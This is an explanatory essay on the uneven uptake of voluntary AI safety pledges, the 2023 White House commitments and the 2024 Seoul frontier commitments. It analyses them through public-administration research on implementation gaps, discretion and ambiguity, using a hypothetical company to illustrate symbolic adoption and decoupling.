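# Why AI companies take up voluntary safety commitments unevenly, and what this means for their effect

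## What AI companies have pledged and what counts as uptake

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, develop general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2023, governments have asked these companies, and some well behind the frontier, to make voluntary safety commitments. A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise to act in a stated way, with no legal penalty for breaking the promise itself. A company that formally agrees to a set of such promises is a signatory.

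Companies have treated the same promises differently. Twenty have agreed to each publish a policy on severe risks, a pledge first made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December 2025, twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

A safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. Most frameworks rest on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or stop. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR compared, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can give people with basic training meaningful help in creating known biological threats.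 OpenAI promised not to deploy such a model until it had sufficiently minimised the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, safeguards also apply during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release the model.

Governments are still collecting pledges. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes another set agreed in Britain. But the two older texts, from 2023 and 2024, have a much longer record.

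### The White House commitments of 2023

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 21 July the White House announced that these four companies, together with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, had agreed to eight commitments.

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) groups the commitments under safety, security, and trust. Under safety, companies promised to red-team their models (have people attack them to find out what harm they can do) and to work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and one another. Under security, they promised to protect unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments, under trust, are to mark AI-generated audio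 and images, report publicly on what each significant new model can and cannot do, research societal risks such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Breaches of some of these commitments are much easier to identify than others. A company that releases a major new model without a report on its safety evaluations has plainly missed the sixth commitment. It is much harder to say what would violate the seventh, under which companies commit "generally to empowering trust and safety teams". When Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), they found no criteria in the text for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The White House also set up no way to monitor the companies. Fortune's *Amazon,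 Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that some commitments involved third-party oversight but did not specify who would do the auditing. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023, and the text changed for them. The July promises about particular models had covered only models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this excluded every system no more capable than GPT-4. The restriction mattered less for frontier developers, whose next flagship models would probably be covered, but it could have made the same promises nearly meaningless for a company like Salesforce or Cohere, which might release models for years without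 surpassing GPT-4.

The September text of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead sets the threshold at the most advanced model that the signing company itself has produced, so a developer well behind the frontier now had to red-team its next flagship. Both versions excluded models weaker than the company's existing best one. The September text also adds qualifiers, saying that companies would red-team "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations" and would give attention to the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The later signatories therefore made promises that covered more of their models but were somewhat less strict. Some promises still did not suit the companies making them. Wang and colleagues give the example of companies that promised to guard model weights though they largely do not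 develop models.

Apple joined alone in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

| Date | Pledge | Companies that joined |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection |
| 12 September 2023 | White House | Nvidia, IBM, Adobe, Salesforce, Palantir, Cohere, Scale AI, Stability AI |
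| 21 May 2024 | Seoul | From the US: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI. From elsewhere: Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Samsung Electronics and Naver (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), Zhipu.ai (China) |
| 26 July 2024 | White House | Apple |
| 7 February 2025 | Seoul | Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax, 01.ai |

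### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed by sixteen companies, on the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. The text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers all eight White House commitments in one sentence as "current best practices". It then adds commitments on severe risks. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to explain how it would keep its models below those thresholds, and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if it could not. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

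That summit opened in Paris on Monday 10 February 2025. The British government added four companies to the list on the Friday before, and MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. Any of them that still lacked a framework had three days to write one before the summit.

The promise to stop is the most striking part of the text. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes it as a strong pre-commitment that ensures preventing an emergency comes before commercial pressure to deploy. The promise supports that description when read alone, but the surrounding paragraphs make it look weaker because they leave the signatories a great deal of freedom to decide whether, when and how to act.

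| Subject | What the company must do | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Framework (preamble) | Publish it before the summit in France | Its length and detail; its approach "may evolve", with public reasons |
| Risk assessment (I) | Assess risks before deployment | Whether to assess "before and during training" as well; how far to use outside evaluators |
| Thresholds (II) | Set them and check whether a model has crossed them | Where they lie; how much say its home government has |
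| Stopping (IV) | Neither develop nor deploy if mitigations cannot keep risk below the thresholds | Whether the remaining risk is in fact below them |
| Governance (VI) | Assign roles and responsibilities | What counts as "sufficient resources" |
| Transparency (VII) | Report publicly on implementation | What to withhold as too risky or too commercially sensitive |
| Outsiders (VIII) | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk | Whether they take part, since the wording is "how, if at all" |

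The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight numbered paragraphs, mostly beside training-time assessment, outside evaluation and the role of governments. In these areas, someone other than the company might have had a say, or the company might have had to interrupt expensive work. The main duties follow the word "will", while many of the details that would make a duty checkable follow "should". For example, thresholds "should" come with specific examples and an explanation of how the company chose them.

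These choices matter more in combination than individually. A company that writes its own threshold, runs its own test and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable will rarely find that it has to stop. The promise can still have value, since a company can write a demanding threshold and stick to it. But how much the Seoul text constrains a company depends heavily on what that company later put in its framework.

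The scope is also loose. The commitments apply to "frontier AI", defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. On a strict reading, the thresholds apply to none of a signatory's models if its best one trails the leaders, but the signatory has still promised to publish a framework.

### How far the pledges are top-down

Public administration researchers call a policy top-down when a central authority sets its goals and other organisations carry it out. The implementation gap is the difference between what a policy was intended to do and what happens in practice. Both ideas come from work on laws and public programmes, so they only partly fit the AI companies' pledges.

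Governments convened the companies and set the outcomes. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* described the 2023 process as "coordinated by the White House". The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that the administration consulted twenty other governments on the commitments. At Seoul, the host governments announced a common text and deadline.

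It is less clear how much of that text the companies shaped. In the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the British side says the two governments "secured" the commitments, while the South Korean minister credits global AI companies with establishing them in collaboration with the governments. The central idea came from outside government. METR proposed frameworks of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had one before the summit. The Seoul commitments drew inspiration from these frameworks, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy. OpenAI's vice president of global affairs welcomed the commitments as a step toward "broader implementation" of practices like her company's framework.

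The Seoul commitments therefore required quite different amounts of work from different companies. Three signatories had to maintain and perhaps improve a framework they already had, while a company with no framework had to find staff, choose risks to track and design tests. This also makes it harder to estimate what the pledge achieved. If the companies with the best frameworks had them before they signed, their good showing is partly a selection effect, a difference between members and non-members that existed before the members joined.

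Uptake is also hard to judge because the companies wrote the operative rules. In an ordinary top-down policy, an observer can compare practice with what the authority intended. Here an observer can compare a company's practice with both the outcome that governments announced and the framework that the company published, and a company can fully comply with its own framework while falling well short of that outcome.

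### Five steps of uptake

Uptake means how far an organisation has moved from signing a pledge to keeping it. It has five steps:

1. Signing: the company formally agrees to the commitments.
2. Publishing: it releases the safety framework or other document that it promised.
3. Specifying: it writes thresholds, tests and consequences definite enough for an outsider to tell whether it has kept to them.
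4. Acting: it runs the tests, applies the safeguards and reports the results.
5. Keeping to the pledge when it is costly: it still does these things when they delay a product, lose it revenue or let a rival get ahead.

Companies don't always take the steps in this order. OpenAI and Anthropic published frameworks before they signed at Seoul. A company can also take action without disclosing it, for example by guarding its model weights very well. Wang and colleagues allow for this possibility, since they scored companies on public disclosures alone and only one of the White House commitments, on public reporting, required disclosure.

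METR's comparison already shows the gap between publishing and specifying. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, while those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia did not. This isn't automatically a breach, because the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimated risk or by where they deploy a model. But the text also notes that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and vague frameworks don't meet that standard. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which also covered twelve companies, found commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether companies had kept them. If a company skips the third step, it is very hard for outsiders to judge the fourth and fifth.

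Companies can agree to a commitment and then not act on it. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet provided that access.

Whether a company appears to have taken up a commitment depends on which step is measured. Suppose a company called Tarn AI signs the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and a newspaper that counts signatories lists it among the responsible developers. In January 2025 Tarn publishes a six-page framework in which it promises to "evaluate biological risks and apply proportionate safeguards". Tarn has met the deadline, so a tracker of published frameworks marks it as compliant. But the promise is too vague for any test result to show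 that Tarn has broken it. Joining a scheme or publishing a policy without changing conduct is called symbolic adoption, and Tarn would be an example if it did nothing more.

Later that year Tarn rewrites the document to name a test of whether a model helps novices plan the production of a known pathogen. It sets a threshold and promises not to sell any model that scores above it until outside experts have tried and failed to get around the model's filters. Tarn has now specified its pledge. Its next model goes on sale in March 2026, but the safety team doesn't run the test until April. Tarn would score well on the text of its framework, even though the dates show that it did not act on the pledge. If Tarn usually works this way, the term is decoupling, which means keeping a formal policy for outsiders to see without following it in daily practice.

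Suppose instead that Tarn runs the test on time and the model scores well below the mark. Tarn has acted on its pledge, but doing so took only a few weeks of staff time. Nobody yet knows whether it would keep the pledge if that meant giving up more. Then the next model scores above the mark, the filters are not ready, and a competitor will launch in two weeks. Tarn could delay, which would be the fifth step, or release the model anyway, which would be a plain breach.

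Tarn could also raise the pass mark, publish the change with its reasons, and then release the model. It would then have formally kept to both its framework and the Seoul text, which allows approaches to evolve if companies explain why. But if the real reason was the approaching launch, Tarn would still have failed at the fifth step, because it changed the rule when following it would have interfered with the launch. An outsider would struggle to prove this, since tests are sometimes badly designed and a company may have good grounds for correcting one. Proving it would be harder still if Tarn left the change out of its summary of the revision. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a company does not identify in its own account of a revision.

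## Why a policy set at the top weakens on its way into practice

When a company falls short of a pledge, that alone is weak evidence of bad faith. Sometimes the company never meant to keep the pledge, but public programmes have also fallen far short where nearly everyone involved wanted them to work.

### Oakland and the arithmetic of agreement

The best-known case comes from *Implementation* (1973), by the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky. In the late 1960s the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, tried to create permanent jobs for minority workers in Oakland, California. It would fund a hangar and a terminal, and a private company would lease the terminal, expand, and hire minority workers. In *The EDA in Oakland*, a retrospective on the book, O'Toole (2011) notes that the project had its money, local parties seemed to favour it, and there was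 little conflict. Yet after several years, almost nothing had happened.

Pressman and Wildavsky attribute this to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". Many participants had to give their approval, and they had to keep to agreements after reaching them. A party could want the jobs and still cause delay because it had other commitments or felt less urgency than the rest.

Pressman and Wildavsky then calculated how quickly small doubts add up. They counted 70 agreements that the project needed. If each has the same chance *p* of going through, independently of the others, the chance that all 70 go through is *p*^70. The calculation assumes that nobody opposes the project. The overall chance is about one in six million if *p* is 0.80, about one in 1,600 if it is 0.90, and just under one in two even if it is 0.99. At 0.80, the overall chance falls below one half by the fourth agreement.

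Many public programmes succeed, although on these figures few would. Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, replied that a refusal is rarely final and that decisions are often linked. People who want a policy to go through can ask again, package several approvals into one, or start a bandwagon in which early agreement makes later agreement more likely. The table shows how much each of these changes the result. The sizes of the packages and the bandwagon effect are illustrative, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

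| Assumption about the 70 agreements | Chance that all go through |
|---|---|
| Independent, 0.80 each, one try | 0.00000016 |
| Independent, 0.90 each, one try | 0.0006 |
| Independent, 0.99 each, one try | 0.49 |
| Independent, 0.80 each, up to two tries | 0.06 |
| Independent, 0.80 each, up to three tries | 0.57 |
| Ten packages of seven, 0.80 for each package, one try | 0.11 |
| First party 0.80, then 0.99 for each party once all before it have agreed | 0.40 |

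A party with a 0.80 chance of agreeing each time it is asked has a 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20, or 0.008, chance of refusing three times in a row. Each agreement therefore has a 0.992 chance of being reached within three tries, and the chance of reaching all 70 is 0.992^70, or about 0.57.

Persistence makes the project much more likely to succeed, but it takes time. With a 0.80 chance at each request and up to three tries, the 70 agreements involve about 17 refusals on average. If each refusal adds two months and the agreements come one after another, the project runs almost three years late. Bowen's reply therefore weakens the prediction of failure much more than the prediction of delay.

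Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the model's probabilities and concluded that it fits only one special case of implementation. O'Toole adds that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted their theory to the Oakland story after the fact. The story itself is also open to dispute. Oakland's mayor, John Reading, wrote to the New York Times that the port credited the terminal and an industrial park with more than 5,000 jobs, about 40 percent of them for minority workers. If his figures were right, part of what looked like failure was delay. The arithmetic is best read as showing that general goodwill doesn't guarantee prompt action, and it can't be used to estimate how often policies fail.

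### The Seoul commitments against the conditions for success

Other researchers asked what conditions a policy needs to be carried out in full. *Problems of Policy Implementation*, a British public health teaching text from HealthKnowledge, reproduces the ten barriers that Lewis Gunn listed in 1978. It also gives a general list of top-down conditions, which largely matches the one that Paul Sabatier and Daniel Mazmanian developed in 1979 and 1980. Gunn's list overlaps heavily with Sabatier and Mazmanian's, but Gunn says more about chains of dependence, while they put more weight on incentives and sanctions. The table combines their main conditions and shows how far the 2024 Seoul commitments meet each one.

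| Condition | Do the Seoul commitments meet it? |
|---|---|
| A valid theory of cause and effect, with few intervening links | Doubtful. A halt reduces the risk only if tests detect the dangerous ability and no rival releases a similar model |
| Clear objectives that the parties agree on | Partly. Companies agreed to keep severe risks below thresholds, but each decides where its thresholds lie |
| Fully specified tasks in the right order | Partly. Publication had a deadline, but much of the rest applies "as appropriate" |
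| Enough time and resources | Varies. The first sixteen companies had almost nine months to publish and the last four had three days; each judges what resources are "sufficient" |
| Few dependencies on other parties | Largely. A company can write a framework, run tests and delay a model by itself |
| Good communication and coordination | Partly. Signatories share one text but write separate frameworks |
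| Skilled and committed implementers | Varies. Three companies already had frameworks when they signed |
| No outside circumstances that get in the way | Doubtful. A rival's launch can make delay expensive at any time |
| Authority to secure compliance, with incentives and sanctions | No. The promise carries no legal penalty |

The commitments do best on dependencies, which caused the trouble in Oakland, because a signatory did not need a chain of 70 outside approvals to produce its framework. It may still need a shorter chain of internal approvals from researchers, lawyers, product managers and the chief executive. If each approval has a 0.95 chance of being given the first time, the chance of getting them all is 0.77 with five approvals and 0.46 with fifteen. Two equally willing companies could therefore publish months apart because one needs more approvals.

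In Oakland, nothing got built without agreement. At an AI company, the effect of disagreement depends on the company's procedures. If the safety team must approve the test results before a model is released, disagreement delays the release, but if the release goes ahead on schedule unless somebody stops it, the safeguard is delayed instead. A framework that looks demanding on paper can therefore have very little force, depending on who needs whose permission.

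Researchers also dispute whether fewer links are always better. Alexander concluded that successful implementation may require organisations to depend on one another. That is plausible for AI companies. A developer that needed an outside tester's approval to sell a model would depend on one more organisation, but would probably have a stronger reason to run the tests on time.

A policy can fail even if everyone carries it out, because it may not meet the condition about cause and effect. In *The polity of implementation*, Sager and Gofen (2022) distinguish design failure, where the policy's theory of change is wrong, from implementation failure, where the promised actions don't happen. Even if every signatory kept its Seoul pledge, a developer that never signed could still cause the harm the pledges were meant to prevent. Partial compliance may also achieve less than it appears to. If five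 developers can each build a dangerous model, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its pledge, the chance that all five keep it is about 59%.

Mazmanian and Sabatier also asked how tractable the underlying problem is. CSUN's *Implementation Issues for Programs and Standards* lists technical uncertainty first under that heading. The Seoul signatories' task was hard in this respect, because they promised to measure and contain risks from models they had not yet built.

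Sanctions are the most obvious omission, and Sager and Gofen describe three relevant cases. Belgium tried to move mental healthcare away from hospitals through soft regulation and voluntary action. A researcher who studied the reform concluded that this was not enough to overcome habits and professional values built up over 40 years. In Switzerland, the federal government offered cantons (member states) money for joint development projects but could not punish those that refused. Competition and differences between cantons hindered cooperation, and the researchers concluded that the policy needed stronger central steering if it depended on cooperation. In the Pakistani province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a 2014 law penalised public servants who failed to deliver services and compensated the citizens affected. Services improved even at an early stage.

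These cases all suggest that sanctions matter, but they cannot separate the effect of sanctions from the many other differences between the three countries. The policies also concerned public services rather than companies racing to sell a product. The Swiss case is probably the closest to the AI pledges, since the cantons were competitors and remained free to decline.

A recommendation can have some effect even without sanctions. In 1990 Britain's Royal College of Surgeons recommended that every major surgical hospital set up an acute pain service, because hospitals had long treated pain after operations badly. HealthKnowledge reports that most hospitals had such a service in some form by 2002, but that many services struggled to change routine care on the wards. Staff at three hospitals told researchers that people disagreed about whether improvement was needed, what the new service was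 for and whose job it was. Setting up a service was equivalent to an AI company publishing a safety framework, and many hospitals still had trouble putting theirs into practice.

HealthKnowledge warns that all the conditions are very unlikely to hold at once, so a policy that misses several may still succeed. The lack of a legal penalty applies to every signatory, so it cannot explain on its own why they differ. But it does give differences in staff, commitment and commercial pressure more influence over what each company does.

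### Failures that begin with the policy-makers

A policy can weaken because of the people who make it as well as the organisations that carry it out. *Policy failure and the policy-implementation gap* (Hudson, Hunter and Peckham, 2019) identifies four causes of policy failure, and policy-makers are at least partly responsible for all of them.

The first cause is overly optimistic expectations. Hudson and colleagues cite a National Audit Office review of large British government projects, which found that officials too often underestimated time, costs and risks and overestimated benefits. The second is dispersed governance, where a central authority depends on bodies with some power of their own and may be unable to see how they adapt its policy. The third is that policy-makers often involve too few of the people who will have to do the work. The last is the political cycle, because politicians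 get more credit for passing a measure than for preventing later problems, and have often moved on by the time it fails.

The AI pledges do fairly well on collaboration, since several companies had already written frameworks of the kind the Seoul commitments called for. They do much worse on dispersed governance, because the signatories are private companies in many countries and governments cannot readily see much of what matters inside them. The political cycle also worked against the pledges. By the Seoul deadline in February 2025, Britain had a new governing party and the United States had a new president, so the politicians who had announced the commitments were no longer in power to press for them.

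Hudson and colleagues also report a list of barriers to compliance by the political scientist Kent Weaver, which helps to separate companies that won't comply from those that can't:

- Monitoring: compliance is difficult or costly to check.
- Resources: the organisation lacks the means to comply even if it wants to.
- Autonomy: it lacks the power to make the necessary decision.
- Information: it doesn't know something that would make compliance more likely.
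- Attitude: there is hostility and mistrust.

Companies might miss the same safety commitment for different reasons. A small developer may lack resources, such as biologists on its staff, a research team may lack autonomy because its parent company sets the launch dates, and a third company may think the commitment is foolish. An outsider who sees only that a test result is missing could not tell which reason applies, yet each calls for a different remedy. Training or shared tests might help the small developer but would do nothing for the company that is hostile to the commitment.

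Governments can save on monitoring by letting organisations assess themselves, but Hudson and colleagues warn that this invites "grade inflation". That risk is high for the Seoul signatories, which judge their own results.

The four causes come from a review of earlier work, much of it on British government, and Hudson and colleagues do not measure how much each contributes. The list is useful as a set of possible causes to check when a pledge fails, but it can't show why any particular pledge failed.

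### Whether a top-down style produces the gap

One popular explanation is that a central government alienates the people it relies on when it imposes strict targets, and that partnership would get better results. If this were generally true, pledges that governments worked out with companies should do better than imposed rules.

Cairney (2009), in *Implementation and the Governance Problem*, tested this idea by comparing England with Scotland and Wales, which gained their own governments in 1999. England had stricter targets and a more fragmented set of organisations delivering services, while the Scottish and Welsh governments relied more on consultation and close relations with local councils. The gap between policy and practice should therefore have been larger in England. But in about 250 interviews from 1999 to 2007, mostly about health, education and local government, interest groups,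 civil servants and elected officials were more likely to report implementation problems in Scotland and Wales.

In housing, for example, Scotland and Wales both set higher minimum standards than England. Many Welsh councils then left the standard out of their business plans, and Scotland had serious delays in submitting and assessing plans. The UK government enforced its lower standard in England and monitored councils' performance. As a result, people came to see England as putting its policy into practice and Scotland and Wales as writing strategies.

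One of Cairney's explanations is that the old conditions matter whatever the style of government. Welsh ministers worked closely with mental health groups on a plan for services, but the plan lacked money and political drive. Scotland had similarly good relations with such groups and, with more political will and stable local partnerships, had few compliance problems.

Groups that had helped to write a policy also expected it to be carried out in full, while their governments deliberately left local councils room to adapt it. The Scottish government promised "free" personal care for older people, but councils then kept waiting lists and argued about whether the payments covered preparing meals. If the gap is the distance between expectations and results, a grander announcement widens it even when the results are the same.

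The UK government also influenced how people judged the success of the Scottish and Welsh health services. It had more money and managers for cutting hospital waiting times, and public attention to waiting times made those services look worse than they might have on measures they chose themselves.

The study's interviews recorded perceptions, often from groups with an interest in the outcome, and Cairney notes that such groups may exaggerate their demands when they bargain with government. The comparison therefore cannot show that services in Scotland and Wales fell further short. It does count against the simple claim that a top-down style causes the gap, because people reported a larger gap where that style was weaker. Similarly, companies that helped shape the AI pledges may still fail to carry them out. A modest pledge may also change more than an ambitious one if only the modest one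 is checked.

### Whether "gap" is a fair measure

All of this research measures practice against what policymakers intended. Researchers who study implementation from the bottom up, starting with the people who carry it out, object that this takes the policymakers' side without argument. As Cairney summarises their case, an organisation faces many demands at once, including contradictory policies from the same government, and no single authority can expect to get everything it asked for. People closer to the work may also know better what is needed, so a departure from the plan can be an improvement, even though calling it a "gap" makes it sound like a fault.

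The objection has some force for AI. A company whose models run only inside its customers' closed systems might sensibly control risk by limiting who can use them. An outsider who looks only for capability thresholds would record a gap even though the company already had the danger under control. It is also unclear whose intention should count, since both governments and companies contributed to the text. Failure is also a matter of degree. Hudson and colleagues quote the policy scholar Allan McConnell, who found that even classic policy failures "also produced small and modest successes".

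Voters elect governments, so the usual democratic objection to letting lower bodies rewrite policy as they carry it out is that voters can no longer hold anyone responsible for the result. This objection is strong when a local agency ignores a law, but weaker for the Seoul commitments, which no legislature passed and which cover companies from countries whose voters elected neither host government.

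Because companies make voluntary pledges themselves, comparing a company's conduct with its own public promise does not require anyone to assume that governments knew best. If the company finds a better way to control the risk, it can say so openly and change the promise. But this measure favours companies that promise very little. A company with a vague framework may show no gap between promise and conduct, so a fair comparison has to record how demanding each promise was as well as whether the company kept it.

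## How discretion and vague wording produce different results in different organisations

Discretion is the freedom a policy leaves to those who carry it out to decide whether, when and how to act. According to Hawker's *Policy implementation*, writers on government thought for most of the twentieth century that junior officials had too little discretion to weaken control from the top. Later researchers saw it as a main reason why people carry out the same policy in different ways. The Seoul commitments give their signatories wide discretion, so this research should help to explain why companies that signed the same text then acted differently.

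### How working rules become the policy

The classic account is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), in which the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers, lower-court judges and other public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide freedom in how they treat them. He argues that these workers' decisions, routines and coping devices "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

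The process starts with a worker who has too many cases and unclear goals. The official rules don't settle what to do, because they are too general for the case at hand or too numerous to apply in full, so the worker needs a shortcut for deciding which cases get attention and how much. Once colleagues use the same shortcut every day, it determines what citizens get from the policy. Lipsky cites an observer of one criminal court who found that it handled 72 percent of its cases in a minute or less. A judge can't give each defendant individual consideration in that time, even if the law promises it, and has to use a quicker way to decide.

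Stricter rules don't always solve this. In December 1968, under pressure from the federal government, the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule meant to racially integrate its housing projects. Staff were to offer each applicant places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and anyone who refused all three went to the bottom of the waiting list. Many employees disliked the rule and wanted to keep serving the elderly, poor white tenants who lived in the better projects. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies. Because files went missing, staff could help an applicant just by finding theirs. Some managers didn't report vacancies to the central office. The plan failed even though its central rule was very specific.

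Discretion can also correct a bad rule. US veterans' hospitals could once treat only patients they admitted, with an exception for tests and other care before a planned admission. Doctors appear to have used the exception to treat people who needed care but not a bed, and whom they never expected to admit. When the hospitals began to allow outpatient care, one of them took 148 outpatients in five months, while the number receiving care before admission fell from 122 to 73. Fifty-one patients moved directly from the pre-admission list to the outpatient list.

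The staff who test a model before release are probably an AI company's closest equivalent to Lipsky's workers. Suppose a framework requires "testing for biological risks before deployment" and the testers have ten days. They must decide how many questions to ask, how hard to try to get dangerous answers out of the model, and what to do about a borderline result. They might run a standard set of questions and call in biologists only if the score is double the previous model's. That rule would then be the company's policy on biological risk, and another company with an identical framework but six weeks for testing could have a much stricter policy.

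Lipsky lists five conditions that usually come with street-level work: inadequate resources, demand that grows to meet supply, vague or conflicting goals, performance that is hard to measure, and clients who have little choice about using the service. He warns that his analysis is less likely to hold without them. A legal aid lawyer with four or five cases, for example, will behave differently from one with many more. Model testers plausibly face vague goals and hard-to-measure performance, but they have no queue of clients, and their resources depend on the company. His account should therefore fit a rushed testing team much better than one with plenty of time.

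In Lipsky's account, managers want the agency's goals met, while workers often want to get through the day's cases safely and keep their independence. At an AI company, the testers may instead care more about the safety pledge than the executives who set the launch date. The testers' discretion could then make the pledge stronger in practice than on paper, as long as they have some means of resisting a manager who wants a quick answer.

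### Starting from the conduct to be changed

If the people at the bottom have this much influence, it makes sense to design a policy around them. Elmore (1979) proposed a way to do so in *Backward mapping*. Ordinary planning, which he called forward mapping, starts with what policymakers want and works out what each level below them must do. Backward mapping starts with the specific conduct that makes a policy necessary. The planner then works upward, asking how far each level can affect that conduct and what it would need in order to do so. Money and authority should go to the levels that can affect it most.

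An AI pledge might be meant to stop a company from releasing a model before the danger tests are finished. The testers can report early problems but usually can't move the launch date. The executive who approves the launch can move it, but has little reason to if the company judges her on shipping products. The board could require a finished test report before approval. A government could penalise the company for skipping the tests, for instance by refusing to buy the model, but officials aren't present when the company decides.

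This exercise suggests a fairly mundane promise, that nobody may approve a launch without a completed test report. The Seoul text calls for companies to assign roles and responsibilities, which is compatible with that promise but doesn't require it.

The result of backward mapping depends heavily on which conduct the planner picks, so the method still relies on central judgement. If the problem is that several companies are hurrying because the others are, no executive at a single company can do much about it, and the mapping leads back up to governments or to an agreement between companies.

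### Matland's four kinds of implementation

By the 1990s, most researchers started from either the policymaker's goals or local practice. Matland (1995), in *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature*, argued that each approach suits certain policies, and that the right approach for a policy can be judged from two of its properties.

Ambiguity is how unclear a policy is about its goals or the means of reaching them. Conflict is how far the goals or means are incompatible. Coleman, Billings and colleagues stress in *Ambiguity and Conflict in Policy Implementation* that conflict doesn't require open opposition. A policy that everyone supports can still be high in conflict if achieving one of its goals makes another impossible. Combining high or low ambiguity with high or low conflict gives four kinds of implementation.

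| Kind | Ambiguity | Conflict | What decides the outcome | Expected variation between sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Low | Low | Resources | Little, provided that sites have the money, staff and information they need |
| Political | Low | High | Power | Sites comply where somebody can compel or persuade them; refusals are fairly easy to spot |
| Experimental | High | Low | Local context, including who takes part | Wide, because sites try different things |
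| Symbolic | High | High | Strength of local coalitions | Wide, depending on which group is strongest at each site |

The top-down conditions for success best describe administrative implementation. Everyone knows what to do and few people mind doing it, so a site that fails probably lacks the resources. Boston's housing rule fits political implementation, because it was clear but many of the staff applying it didn't want it to work. More money for the housing offices might have reduced the chaos without making those employees more willing to help the rule succeed.

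School desegregation in the United States was at first closer to the symbolic kind. In 1955 the Supreme Court told states to integrate their schools "with all deliberate speed", and southern states used the vagueness of the phrase to justify resistance. Many did not integrate substantially until the late 1960s, after further rulings on how they had to do it.

Under symbolic implementation, some sites may change a great deal because the people who want change are in control there, but the central text has little influence over which sites those are. This differs from symbolic adoption, where an organisation joins a scheme and changes nothing.

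Matland doesn't treat ambiguity as a flaw, since it can help people agree on a policy. The drawback comes later, when the policy is carried out. In *Policies that Succeed and Programs that Fail*, a study of Greek higher education, Zahariadis and Exadaktylos (2016) explain that ambiguity leaves those who put a law into practice room to interpret it. The phrase "as appropriate" may have helped to get sixteen companies from several continents to sign one text in Seoul. If so, getting them to agree meant accepting some differences in what they did afterwards.

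Critics cited by Coleman and colleagues object that the model doesn't explain why implementation happens and can't predict how particular implementers will behave. These objections seem right, but the model is more useful for predicting what kind of factor will separate good sites from bad ones, such as money in one case and internal politics in another.

### What happened when local bodies could adapt a national policy

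Coleman and colleagues used the model to study the Vanguard programme in the English health service, which ran for three years from 2015. The national body, NHS England, paid selected areas to try new ways of joining up hospitals, family doctors and social care. It deliberately left the details to those areas, but it also wanted the programme to produce standard models of care that the rest of the country could copy.

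The researchers analysed the programme's published documents to identify its goals, then interviewed people who had run, advised or worked with it at national level. At first the programme looked experimental, with much ambiguity and little conflict. Interviewees thought local freedom had produced more energy and enthusiasm than centrally driven schemes usually do.

Then the national body narrowed its measures of success to a few hospital statistics, such as emergency admissions and bed days. After two years, continued funding depended on improving these statistics, although they had not been among the original goals and some sites had barely started the relevant work. Sites felt pressure to produce good news. National leaders announced that the approach would spread across the country before anyone had defined the models involved, and the frameworks eventually published were still vague.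 The researchers concluded that the programme had been high in conflict all along, because letting each area design its own service was incompatible with the goal of a standard product.

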